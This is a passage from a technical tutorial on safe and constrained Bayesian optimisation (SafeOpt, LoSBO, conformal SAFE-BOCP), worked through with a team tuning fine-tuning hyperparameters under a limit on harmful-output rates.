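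The software draws joint samples of performance and harm at 2,000 settings and records the best safe performance in each draw, y*. Knowing y* would rule out only one outcome at a candidate setting, that the setting is safe and performs better than y*. Let p be the predicted probability of that outcome. When trials return exact harm values, the first term of the information gain is −ln(1 − p), which is near zero if the setting is almost certainly unsafe or almost certainly worse than y*. A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than an exact value, and the full formula corrects for this.

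They compared the rules on ten tuning problems with 20 repetitions each. In six, the limit applied to the size of the model. The other four resemble tuning a content filter, because the search had to minimise errors on one class of examples while keeping errors on the other class below a limit. When violations returned no performance score, the results were:

| Rule | Trials over the limit | Average rank (lower is better) |
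|---|---|---|
| Constrained expected improvement | 24% | 6.14 |
| Entropy search, cautious version | 39% | 5.60 |
| Entropy search, permissive version | 47% | 5.17 |
| Enter the worst performance so far for each violation | 28% | 5.77 |

The cautious version accepts settings with up to a 10% chance of failing, and the permissive version accepts up to 90%. Versions that crossed the limit more often had better final results, so crossing it is reasonable when a violation wastes only computation. However, the ranks are close together, and Perrone and colleagues give no error bars.

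The last row does not contradict the previous section's warning against made-up values, because the rank measures only how well the best safe setting performed. A search can find a good setting while its surrogate is badly wrong about the unsafe ones, so the made-up values would later mislead a team that also wants to know which settings are unsafe.

The chat team can score the quality of an unsafe model, but giving such scores to the search can make its results worse. When the entropy search also received performance scores from violations, its average rank worsened from 5.17 to 6.21 for the permissive version, and its share of violations rose from 47% to 53%. Perrone and colleagues connect this with the fact that the best overall performance was in the unsafe region. The extra scores are valid data, so the problem is probably in how the search used them, but the team still has reason to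 watch for a search that keeps returning to excellent but unsafe settings.

### Another harm test or another training run?

So far, each trial has consisted of training a model, scoring its quality and testing it for harm. If the team saves its trained models, it can also test one for harm without training another. Whether that is a better use of the budget than a new training run depends on what the team would learn from each and how much of the budget each would use.

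Expected improvement alone cannot decide whether to measure quality or harm. At an untried setting, a quality score alone leaves the chance of safety too low for the setting to count as the new best, and a harm test alone leaves the predicted quality too low. Both measurements therefore seem worthless, and the search never tries new settings. Gelbart and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They first choose the setting by constrained expected improvement, as if everything would be measured there, and then choose the measurement that should most reduce uncertainty about the location of the best safe setting per unit of computation.

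Hernández-Lobato and colleagues choose the setting and the measurement together. Their method, predictive entropy search with constraints, draws possible versions of performance and harm from the surrogates and finds the best safe setting x* in each. It then calculates how much less uncertain a measurement would be if x* were known. For measurement i, with predictive standard deviation σᵢ now and σᵢ* once x* is known, the information is the average of ln(σᵢ/σᵢ*) over the draws. The method adds up these amounts when one trial gives several measurements, so the software can compare any combination:

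| Option | Information | Cost | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run, with both tests | 0.11 (quality) + 0.29 (harm) | 5 | 0.08 |
| Second harm test on a saved model | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the team should run the second harm test. The additional prompts will give a more precise estimate of the saved model's harm rate, which is enough if the team will deploy that model. They won't measure how much the harm rate varies between training runs, so if the team plans to retrain later with the same settings, it needs another training run.

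On synthetic problems, the method measured a constraint much more often when the best setting lay right at the limit than when the limit made no difference there. In a 15-minute test, one constraint took two seconds to measure and affected the solution, while another took a minute and did not. A search that always measured everything together spent 13 minutes on the irrelevant constraint and 24 seconds on the relevant one. The best search that measured functions separately spent 2.5 minutes on the relevant constraint and came closer to the optimum. Separate measurement brought almost no benefit when every function had to be measured the same number of times, so the gain came from measuring some functions more often than others. Spending extra money on harm tests is therefore worthwhile mainly when the most attractive settings are close to the limit.

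The comparison with constrained expected improvement is more mixed. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used entropy search and constrained expected improvement to tune a neural network that had to make predictions within two milliseconds, with all measurements taken together. After 50 trials, they trained and timed the recommended networks again, counting any that were too slow as having 100% error. The average error was 7% for entropy search and 49% for constrained expected improvement, probably because many of the latter's recommendations broke the time limit on the second measurement. Each rule had only five searches, so the size of this gap is uncertain. On a second problem, tuning a statistical sampling program, the difference between the rules was within the margin of error.

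The knowledge gradient values a measurement more directly, by how much it would improve the final choice. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, build on this idea and recommend the setting with the highest product of predicted quality and probability of being safe. If one setting has a predicted quality of 6.0 and a 70% chance of being safe, its product is 4.2. Another with 5.5 and 95% has a product of 5.2, so it is the current choice. A harm test that settled whether the first is safe would raise the expected result to 0.7 × 6.0 + 0.3 × 5.2 = 5.8, a gain of about 0.5. Another quality test of the first would change the choice only if it raised the predicted quality above 7.5, so the harm test is clearly worth more. Dividing a test's expected gain by the resources it uses gives its score.

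To avoid the chicken-and-egg problem, Wang Lin and colleagues also consider measuring everything at a new setting. A variant that needs less computation uses constrained expected improvement to choose the setting and the knowledge gradient only to choose the measurement. They report better results than existing methods on their benchmarks. The product handles harm poorly in one respect, because it treats an unsafe setting as having a quality of zero, when deploying it could be much worse than deploying nothing. A setting with a quality of 9 and a 60% chance of being safe would score 5.4 and displace the second setting above. The team can keep the idea but, instead of using the product, require 95% confidence that a setting is safe.

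Nguyen and colleagues published a simpler rule in 2024. It uses optimistic estimates of both performance and safety to choose a setting, then measures harm if the risk of a violation is larger than the uncertainty about performance, and performance otherwise.

*Learning What to Evaluate* (2026) uses correlations between measurements to choose what to measure, so that testing one quantity also reduces uncertainty about another. On one test problem, a joint model left less uncertainty about one of two objectives after 45 measurements than separate models did after 90. *Constrained Bayesian Optimisation with Multiple Information Sources* (2026) lets the search use several sources while the limit applies to a target source. For the chat team, human labels could be the target and the automatic judge a cheaper source.

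### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mostly on what a trial returns:

| Situation | Rule to start with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and harm both come back with little noise | Constrained expected improvement | Assumes that errors about performance and harm are independent |
| Measurements are noisy, or several trials run at once | Noisy expected improvement | Never proposes a retest |
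| Violations return no values, and the budget allows 100 trials or more | Balanced version | Can cause more violations; unproven for small budgets |
| Trials return only a verdict on harm | Max-value entropy search | Many violations, and no use of the distance from the limit |
| The team can test harm without training again | Predictive entropy search or the knowledge gradient, per unit of cost | Slower and harder to program; needs realistic costs |
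| No setting is likely to be safe yet | Probability of being safe, times performance above a baseline | Can get stuck just above the limit |

Every rule in the table relies on the harm surrogate. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) found that such surrogates are often poor when the safe settings form a thin strip, because the few trials that are practical cannot locate its edges. If the left-out predictions from the previous section look bad near the limit, a more sophisticated rule will not help, and the team should run its next trials in that region.

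With 30 training runs, two hyperparameters and harm rates based on a few hundred prompts, the chat team is in the second row. It could start with six spread-out settings, including one with a learning rate close to zero, and choose each later setting by noisy expected improvement. After every run, it would decide whether to train another model or test 500 more prompts on the best saved model whose chance of being safe is still below 95%. It would pick whichever is expected to improve the final choice more relative to its cost.

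## Keeping every trial below the harm limit

Suppose the chat team wants to compare learning rates on a small share of real conversations, because stored prompts can't show how users will behave. A trial above the limit would then give people more harmful answers than the team has agreed to accept. The rules in the previous section allow violations in exchange for information, so they are no longer suitable. Even a safe trial does some harm. At a harm rate of 4%, about 400 of 10,000 answers are harmful.

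The team has to establish that a setting is safe before trying it. The best-known method for this is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 and Berkenkamp and colleagues later extended to several constraints. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation.

### From one safe setting to the next

Suppose the team knows that harm at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is at most 2%, and the limit is 5%. It also assumes that harm rises by at most 1 percentage point for each increase of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate. The 3-point gap between 2% and the limit allows three such increases, so under this assumption every learning rate up to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ is safe, although nobody has measured harm there. If harm actually rises twice as fast, it can reach 2 + 3 × 2 = 8% at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is over the limit.

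Mathematicians call this assumption a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the harm rates at two settings never differ by more than a fixed number M times the distance between the settings. One point per step is optimistic for fine-tuning. In the grid of Qi and colleagues, going from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, about four steps, raised harm by 15.7 to 22.8 points depending on the batch size, or an average of 3.9 to 5.7 points per step. At 5.7 points per step, the team could go from 10⁻⁵ only to about 1.13 × 10⁻⁵. Every harm rate in the grid was far above a 5% limit. Harm may rise more slowly below the limit, but the team would need evidence for that.

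### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the algorithm in a general form that covers most variants. With harm as a separate constraint, each round has five steps:

1. Fit one surrogate to performance and one to harm, and calculate the bounds μ(x) ± βσ(x) for each. Here β is the number of standard deviations, not the band width from the previous section. Call the bounds f⁻(x) and f⁺(x) for performance, and h⁻(x) and h⁺(x) for harm. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep it.
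2. Extend the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set has h⁺(x) + M d(x, x′) ≤ L, where d is the distance between the two.
3. Find the settings in the safe set that may be the best, which are those whose f⁺(x) is at least as high as the highest f⁻ in the set.
4. Find the settings that could enlarge the safe set, which are those with h⁻(x) + M d(x, x′) ≤ L for some x′ outside it. If harm at such a setting turned out as low as its bounds allow, x′ could join.
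5. From all the settings found in steps 3 and 4, try the one with the widest bounds, and add the result to the data.

In the example, suppose the search covers learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ upwards in steps of 0.1. The safe set runs from there to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and three of its settings have these bounds:

| Learning rate | Harm | Quality | May be the best | Could enlarge the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
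| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5–1.5% | 4.2–4.5 | No | No |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5–2% | 4.7–4.8 | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5–6% | 4.5–5.6 | Yes | Yes |

The last setting has the widest bounds for both harm and quality, so the search tries it. The surrogate's own upper bound on harm there is 6%, and the setting is in the safe set only because of the slope bound from 10⁻⁵. If the trial narrows its harm bounds to 2.5–3.5%, the 1.5 points left below the harm limit are enough for one more full step, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ joins the safe set.

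Step 5 compares widths in quality points with widths in percentage points, so the team has to put both on a common scale first. Otherwise, one of them may determine every choice.

Some popular versions, especially in robotics, leave out the slope bound and admit a setting only if its own upper bound h⁺(x) is within the limit. That rule would exclude 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. Another variant enlarges the safe set first, then looks for the best setting inside it. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) points out that SafeOpt also uses trials to enlarge the safe set in directions that don't matter for performance. An alternative, GoOSE, first finds the setting that would be best if the doubtful ones turned out to be safe, then chooses trials that extend the safe set towards it.

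### The guarantee and its assumptions

SafeOpt's guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that every trial is safe. The second is that, after enough trials, the search finds a setting whose performance is within a tolerance ε of the best in the reachable safe set. To build this set, start with the settings known to be safe and add every x′ for which

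h(x) + ε + M d(x, x′) ≤ L

for some x already in the set. Repeat until nothing new joins.

The search can fail to reach some safe settings. With steps of 1 point and a tolerance of 0.5 points, it can certify a setting's neighbour as safe only if the setting's own harm is at most 3.5%. A long enough stretch of learning rates with 4% harm would therefore stop the search, even though they are all within the limit.

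"Enough trials" can also be a very large number. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, give the bound for a close relative of SafeOpt as

8β²γ(N + 1) / (ln(1 + η⁻²) ε²),

where N is the number of reachable settings, γ the most information that the trials can give about the functions, and η the noise variance in the surrogate. With β = 3, γ = 5, N = 20, η = 0.1 and a tolerance of half the prior standard deviation, this comes to more than 6,500 trials. The bound is a worst case, and real searches can be much faster, but the second part of the guarantee says little about a search with 30 trials.

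The safety part applies from the first trial. It needs all of the following:

- The starting settings really are safe.
- Harm never changes faster than the slope bound M.
- The harm function suits the kernel, including its length scales, and has a norm no larger than a known number B.
- Measurement errors average zero, and their spread has a known limit.
- The value of β is large enough for the bounds to hold at every setting and in every round at once.
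- The harm function stays the same during the search. On live traffic, a new group of users or a new kind of attack can change it.

The norm measures how sharply a function changes, relative to what the kernel leads one to expect. Suppose that, before any data, the surrogate has a standard deviation of 1 at each of two settings and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The smoothest function that equals 1 at both settings has a norm of 1.05, while the smoothest one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of 3.16. In general, the smallest norm of any function that fits a list of values y is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings.

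### What happens when β is simply 2

The guarantee requires a β derived from the norm, the noise and the data. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation instead used a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. They acknowledge that constants have worked well, but the proof doesn't apply when one is used.

One test of β = 2 used 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, with almost everything else set correctly. The surrogate had the same kernel that generated the functions, and the slope bound was calculated from each function, with 10% added. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average, so a large part of the range was unsafe. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe trial.

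The paper describes this function as randomly generated, but its summary of all 100 functions lists the same figure, 28.62%, as the worst result. The average was 3.95%. The 29% therefore shows how badly β = 2 can fail on a function that meets the assumptions, but it is little evidence of how often β = 2 fails in general. The worst case still matters because a guarantee has to hold for whatever function the team faces, and the team cannot tell beforehand whether its function is one of the bad ones.

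In a related direct test of the bounds with β = 2, part of the true function fell outside them in 27% of the datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. According to the paper, the data came from a quarter of the interval on which the bounds had to hold. Many of the failures may therefore be in places without data, where a careful search would not yet go.

The full comparison also covers the repairs described below. Performance is the share of the best possible result, counted from the safety threshold:

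| Method | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed β, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed β, correct norm (10) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed β, norm set too high (20) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope bound and noise bound only | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

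### Computing β instead

The first repair is to calculate β by a formula that follows from work by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance in the surrogate, and K is the table of kernel values among the tried settings. With the correct norm and δ = 1%, Fiedler and colleagues saw no violations on any of the 100 functions.

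However, the bounds become very wide. Suppose harm has a prior standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the team measures it with a standard error of 0.3 points, which takes about 2,200 prompts at a 2% harm rate. In units of the prior standard deviation, R is 0.1 and λ is 0.01. After one trial, the second term of the formula is 3.7, so with a norm bound of 10, β is 13.7. If the predicted harm at the tried setting is 2%, its upper bound is 2.6% with β = 2 but 6.1% with the computed β. The 6.1% bound is above the limit, so the search cannot certify any neighbour. This probably happened in the 30% of runs that the comparison lists as not started.

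The method also needs a norm bound, and the table shows the effect of a wrong guess. With a bound of 2.5 instead of 10, the average share of runs with violations was 0.86%, within δ = 1%, but on the worst function it was 13%. With a bound of 20, most runs never started. Choosing a very high bound doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how high is enough, and the search stops exploring well before the bound gets that high.

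In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive such a norm bound from what they know about a system. The chat team is in a worse position than most engineers because it has no physical model of how harm depends on a learning rate.

### Relying only on a slope and an error bound

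The same group proposes Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO, which leaves the surrogate out of the safety decision. After measuring harm y at a setting x, the search adds every x′ with

y + E + M d(x, x′) ≤ L,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes two steps. The true harm at x is at most y + E, and moving to x′ adds at most M d(x, x′), so harm at x′ is within the limit. This holds with certainty if M and E are right. The surrogate only decides which of the safe settings to try next, so a poor kernel or a β that is too small can waste trials but can't make one unsafe.

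In the comparison above, this method had no violations, almost always started, and reached the best final performance. But it used a slope bound taken from the true function, which no real team has. There is no proof that the method explores well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't on some functions, although they did not encounter one.

For a harm rate based on counts, no useful E is certain to hold, because a model with 5% harm could give 2,000 harmless answers in a row. The team instead needs a bound that almost always holds. With 2,000 prompts and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.49 points, and a reading more than 1.5 points too low occurs less than once in a thousand trials. Over 20 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is at most 2%. With E = 1.5 and a reading of 2%, only 1.5 points remain below the harm limit, so the safe range from 10⁻⁵ ends at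 about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

A setting just below the limit can also give a reading above it by chance, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to keep the search far enough from the limit that readings stay below it too. With E = 3 in the example, the search could not move at all, and the team would need more prompts per trial.

The slope bound is now the main weakness. Fiedler and colleagues expect engineers to get it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They advise against estimating it during the search, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. The chat team can estimate it offline, because trials on stored prompts put no user at risk. It can measure the steepest rise in harm between neighbouring learning rates and add a margin. This assumes that harm in real conversations changes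 no faster with the learning rate than harm on stored prompts.

Some hyperparameters have no sensible slope bound. If 4% of all messages get exactly the same score from a filter's classifier, moving the threshold past that score changes how the filter treats all of them at once, and harm can jump by up to 4 percentage points.

SafeOpt and LoSBO also become impractical with more than about three hyperparameters, because both compute their sets on a grid. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB needs no grid. It uses each measurement to certify a ball of surrounding settings as safe, then searches each ball for the highest μ(x) + βσ(x), where μ and σ describe performance. Fiedler and colleagues ran this variant on test functions with up to ten inputs. On functions with a single input, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a computed β.

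### Learning the smoothness from data

Two other repairs still use the surrogate to judge which trials are safe, but use data to set it up. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the search. The norm of the surrogate's mean function tends to approach the true norm from below as trials accumulate, so using it directly would be too optimistic. *PACSBO* instead trains a neural network on artificial functions to predict the true norm from the mean function's norm and how densely the trials cover the space.

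The software then runs a second check on the prediction. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms, and adds a margin for the limited number of functions. If the predicted norm is lower than this total, the software generates more functions. If the prediction is still too low at the maximum number of functions, the software multiplies it by a safety factor. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value was 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

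All of this depends on the average norm of the random functions being at least as high as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues say that this can fail, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. The added margin doesn't help with that because it covers only the sampling error in the average. With 5,000 functions whose norms range over 10 units and a confidence of 90%, the margin is only 0.17. Tokmak and colleagues also leave a proof of safety to future work.

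PACSBO uses separate norms for the region around the trials, a slightly larger region and the whole space. This makes sense if harm is smooth near the starting point and changes sharply only far away. But it is risky near the edge of the safe set, because measurements inside the set may not reveal a sharp rise just outside it. In one simulated example, PACSBO and SafeOpt both started by assuming the function was much smoother than it was. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO raised its norm estimate and stayed safe. This shows that the correction can work, but a single example can't establish how often it does.

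Rothfuss and colleagues learn the surrogate's prior mean and kernel from data on earlier, similar tasks. They choose the kernel's parameters to make the confidence intervals as narrow as possible while still containing the measurements as often as they should. They report that safe searches then needed fewer trials on benchmark functions and on a high-precision motion system, without becoming less safe.

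The earlier tasks have to represent the new one, for instance by being random draws from the same process. This is plausible for a machine that runs under slightly different conditions each time. The chat team's earlier projects with one base model may be a poor guide to another. Before Kim and colleagues improved the settings, tuning on Dolly left Qwen2.5-3B with about four times Llama's harm rate. A prior learned from Llama alone would not have predicted such a difference.

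### Simulating the noise, or the whole function

The formula for β assumes that extreme noise values are no more common than in a normal distribution. Tokmak and colleagues drop this assumption by using scenario programming, which replaces a formula for the worst case with many simulated cases. In each round, the software draws random errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as the noise bound. At the confidence level in their experiments, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 128 in the twentieth to get a bound that a new error exceeds at most 10% of the time. β is then the norm plus a term that grows with the combined size of these bounds.

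This suits harm rates in one respect, because their noise depends on the true rate and the number of prompts and is easy to simulate. The team doesn't know the true rate, but within the safe set it can simulate the noise at the limit, where the noise is largest. The method still needs the norm.

The proof as written doesn't establish the theorem's 90% probability of safety for the whole search when the noise setting is 10%, because it bounds the noise for one trial at a time. If 20 such bounds each failed independently 10% of the time, all of them would hold in only 12% of searches. However, one failed bound doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe trial, because β depends on all the bounds together.

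Their experiments had no violations in 200 trials with a simulated robot arm. In a simulated problem with frequent extreme errors, the usual bounds led to unsafe trials and theirs did not. But the usual bounds used a noise level of 0.00001, when the real errors could be thousands of times larger, so much of the difference may come from the wrong noise level rather than the extreme errors.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a norm or a slope bound by simulating whole functions. The software draws a random function and random measurement errors, then changes the function as little as possible so that it fits the measurements minus those errors. After many repetitions, the lowest and highest simulated values at each setting become its bounds, and a setting is in the safe set if its harm bound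 is within the limit. The functions can include jumps, so the method could handle the filter threshold described above.

With 1,000 settings, the standard theory requires 21,338 simulated functions to produce bounds that contain the true function with 90% probability. In one example, only 41 of these functions touched the bounds anywhere. A newer theory uses this small number by counting such functions afterwards, and it required 674 functions for the final bounds and 1,877 in total.

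The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the true function comes from the same random process as the simulated ones. It is an average over functions from that process, so the result for a particular function can be much worse, as the gap between 4% and 29% in the test of β = 2 shows. The figure also applies to each trial separately. If the team adds up the risks to keep the chance of any violation in 20 trials below 5%, it can allow only 0.25% per trial, and the software needs many more simulated functions. Conformal methods, covered in the next section, control the share of unsafe trials instead.

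### Tuning a real pendulum

Tokmak and colleagues also tested their method on a physical Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to balance the pendulum upright by moving the arm. They tuned two of the controller's four parameters on a grid of 10,201 combinations. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its centre position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright.

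The search started from one safe combination and ran for 20 rounds without breaking either limit. The best combination kept the pendulum much steadier than the first one did. PACSBO had earlier tuned the same kind of pendulum with 15 measurements and no failures.

These results show that the methods can find better settings on real equipment, but are weak evidence about the probability of a violation. If each trial had an independent 10% chance of breaking a limit, the risk the method allows, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no violations in 20 trials. The pendulum also measures its own angles, whereas the chat team depends on a judge.

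### When the judge is wrong

The standard formulas for β, including the computed one above, assume that measurement errors average zero. A judge that misses 40% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms breaks this assumption. If a search keeps the flagged rate below 5%, the true harm rate can still be as high as 8.3%, because the judge flags only 60% of harmful answers. A larger β makes it more certain that the flagged rate is below 5%, and testing more prompts measures that rate more precisely, but neither accounts for the harmful answers the judge misses. Scenario programming doesn't require errors to average zero, but its noise model would have to include the judge's misses, so the team would already need to know how common they are.

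The team can convert the harm limit into a limit on the flagged rate, here 3%, only if the judge's sensitivity is the same at every setting. People can check this after a trial by labelling that setting's outputs. Before the trial there are no outputs to label, so the team has to assume a minimum sensitivity for untried settings, much as it has to assume a maximum slope.

The Lipschitz-only rule can include such an assumption because its proof needs a limit on the size of the errors but doesn't require them to average zero. Suppose the judge catches at least 60% of harmful answers at any safe setting. At a true rate of 5%, it understates harm by up to 2 points, and chance adds about 1.2 points with 2,000 prompts, so E = 3.2. A reading of 2% is then too high to allow any move. A reading of 1% leaves 0.8 points below the limit, enough to go from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ if harm rises by at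 most 1 point per step. The search can still proceed, but much more slowly.

The starting setting needs the most care, because every later certificate depends on it. The evidence that it is safe shouldn't come only from the same judge. If people label 150 random answers and find none harmful, the harm rate is at most 2% with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% chance of error adds to the search's own risk, so a search with δ = 1% has a total risk of up to 6%. Raising the confidence in the starting setting to 99% takes 228 harmless answers.

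### When the value is missing or late

A trial can enlarge the safe set only if it gives an upper bound on harm, so Trial 8 in the team's records can't certify anything until people have labelled its 12 blocked answers. The surrogates described earlier for bounded and missing values can give sensible predictions, but they don't solve this problem because the proof behind β covers only noisy numerical measurements, not verdicts or virtual measurements.

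Delays in observing harm are also a problem, because early counts give only lower bounds on the total. If harm can take 90 days to appear, the search can extend its safe set only about four times a year. The team can run several trials at once during the wait, as long as all of them are in the current safe set.

The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, because under its assumptions every setting in the set is safe. On live traffic, the team should add a stopping rule. If late reports put a supposedly safe setting over the limit, or if the harm bounds from two rounds don't overlap at some setting, at least one bound or assumption was wrong. The team should then stop the search, return users to the starting setting if the evidence for it still stands, and find out which assumption failed before running another trial.

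## Allowing a limited share of trials above the limit

SafeOpt can keep every trial safe only if the team knows how sharply harm can change between settings, and teams rarely know this. Another kind of method doesn't need that knowledge, but it lets a chosen share of trials, such as 5%, exceed the harm limit. This can be acceptable when a violation does limited harm and the team can stop it quickly, as when a content filter lets too much through for a day, but not when a chemical reactor could explode.

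### Conformal prediction

These methods build on conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into bounds with a known error rate. Suppose a model predicts a service's harm rate for each day, and on 99 days held back from its training data, the true rate was at most 0.7 percentage points above the prediction. If those days and tomorrow are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 days is equally likely, tomorrow's error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest. Tomorrow's prediction plus 0.7 points is therefore an upper bound that fails with a probability of at most 1%.

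In general, with n held-back errors and an accepted failure rate ε, the team sorts the errors from lowest to highest and adds the error in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, to the prediction. With fewer than 99 errors, that position doesn't exist for ε = 1%, so there is no finite bound. For a lower bound, the team uses prediction minus truth as the error and subtracts instead of adding. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this procedure split conformal prediction, because it splits the data into a training set and a calibration set.

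*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the model doesn't have to be correct. A poor model has larger errors, which only widen the bounds. However, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), and a particular set of 99 days can be unrepresentative. If the errors are independent, there is a 14% chance that the team's 1% bound fails more than 2% of the time.

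A search breaks exchangeability because it selects settings for their low predicted harm, and some of those predictions are low by mistake. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced an online version that doesn't need exchangeability. It checks after each prediction whether the bound held, then adjusts the next bound. A common form, which Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, is

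new width = old width + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, η is the update rate, and α is now the allowed share of misses. With α = 10%, a miss widens the bound by 0.9η and a success narrows it by 0.1η, so nine successes cancel out one miss. As long as the errors stay within a fixed range, the share of misses approaches 10% over time.

### A safe set that reacts to violations

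Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to the safe set. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, selects trials as SafeOpt does, but the number of standard deviations β in the harm bound now depends on the violations so far. The safe set contains the starting settings and every setting with μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ 0, where μ and σ describe the predicted excess harm. After trial t, the software updates a running excess Δ:

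Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(vₜ − a),

where vₜ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a is an internal target below the allowed rate α. It then sets

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ)/2),

treating any Δ below 0 as 0 and any Δ above 1 as 1. An excess of 0 gives β = 0, and the safe set then includes every setting with predicted harm within the limit, even if the chance of a violation is 50%. An excess of 0.5 gives β = 0.67, and 0.95 gives 1.96. At 1 or more, β is infinite and only the starting settings remain.

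The guarantee comes from this last rule. Once Δ reaches 1, the next trial uses a starting setting and can't be a violation, so Δ always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). Since Δ tracks the number of violations minus an allowance for each trial, a ceiling on Δ is also a ceiling on that number. For a search of T trials that starts with an excess of Δ₁, the internal target

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1)

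keeps the share of violations at or below α. If the team measures harm without noise, this holds in every search and for any harm function, including one that jumps or changes over time, provided the starting settings stay safe.

A search can meet such a guarantee even if every new setting it tries is unsafe. For example, with 100 trials, α = 5%, η = 1 and Δ₁ = 0, a is about 3.0%. If the first two trials are violations, Δ rises to 0.97 and then 1.94, and the search has to repeat the starting settings for the next 32 trials. In the worst case, it tries a new setting at trial 35, has another violation, repeats the starting settings for another 32 trials, and has a fourth violation at trial 68. All four new settings were unsafe, but the violation rate is 4%, within the 5% limit, because the other 96 trials repeated the starting settings and count as safe. The guarantee also applies only at the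 planned end of the search. If the team had stopped after trial 35, three of its 35 trials, or 8.6%, would have been violations.

A team could get the same guarantee with any search rule by returning permanently to the starting settings after the fifth violation. SAFE-BOCP's advantage is that it becomes more cautious before the allowed violations run out. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) presents another method that plans around a fixed number of failures. It explores the safe areas it has found, and risks failures outside them when those areas offer no further improvement. Zhang and colleagues object that the method has no formal guarantee, but a strict return to the starting settings after the last allowed failure would provide one.

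### Too few trials to allow a violation

With η = 1 and Δ₁ = 0, the formula for the internal target sets aside two violations as a reserve. A long search can afford this, but a short one can't:

| Planned trials | Violations that a 5% rate allows | Internal target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1 | −5.3% |

A typical small tuning run of 20 trials therefore allows no violations. The proof also needs a positive target, because otherwise Δ never falls, even at the starting settings. With 20 trials, Δ would rise by 0.05 after every safe trial, and a single violation would permanently confine the search to the starting settings.

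Starting more cautiously, with Δ₁ = 0.95, raises the first β from 0 to 1.96 and the target for 50 trials from 1.0% to 3.0%. The target for 30 trials also becomes positive, at 1.6%. A higher update rate raises the target too, but it makes the search respond too strongly to violations. With η = 10 and Δ₁ = 0, one violation in a 30-trial search would confine it to the starting settings for the rest of the run. Whatever the values of η and Δ₁, the target can be positive only if Tα is greater than 1, so a 5% rate needs at least 21 trials.

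### When harm measurements are noisy

Noise can make an unsafe setting look safe, so the noisy version of SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as a violation unless its reading is below the limit by a margin. The margin is large enough that noise hides a violation in any one trial with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). If the noise is independent between trials, the share of true violations stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

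For 50 trials and δ = 10%, the accepted risk per trial is 0.21%, which requires a margin of 2.86 standard errors if the noise is normally distributed. With 2,000 prompts and a 5% limit, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so every reading above 3.6% counts as a violation. A setting with a true harm rate of 4% is safe but would count as a violation about four times out of five. These false violations would soon return the search to its starting settings.

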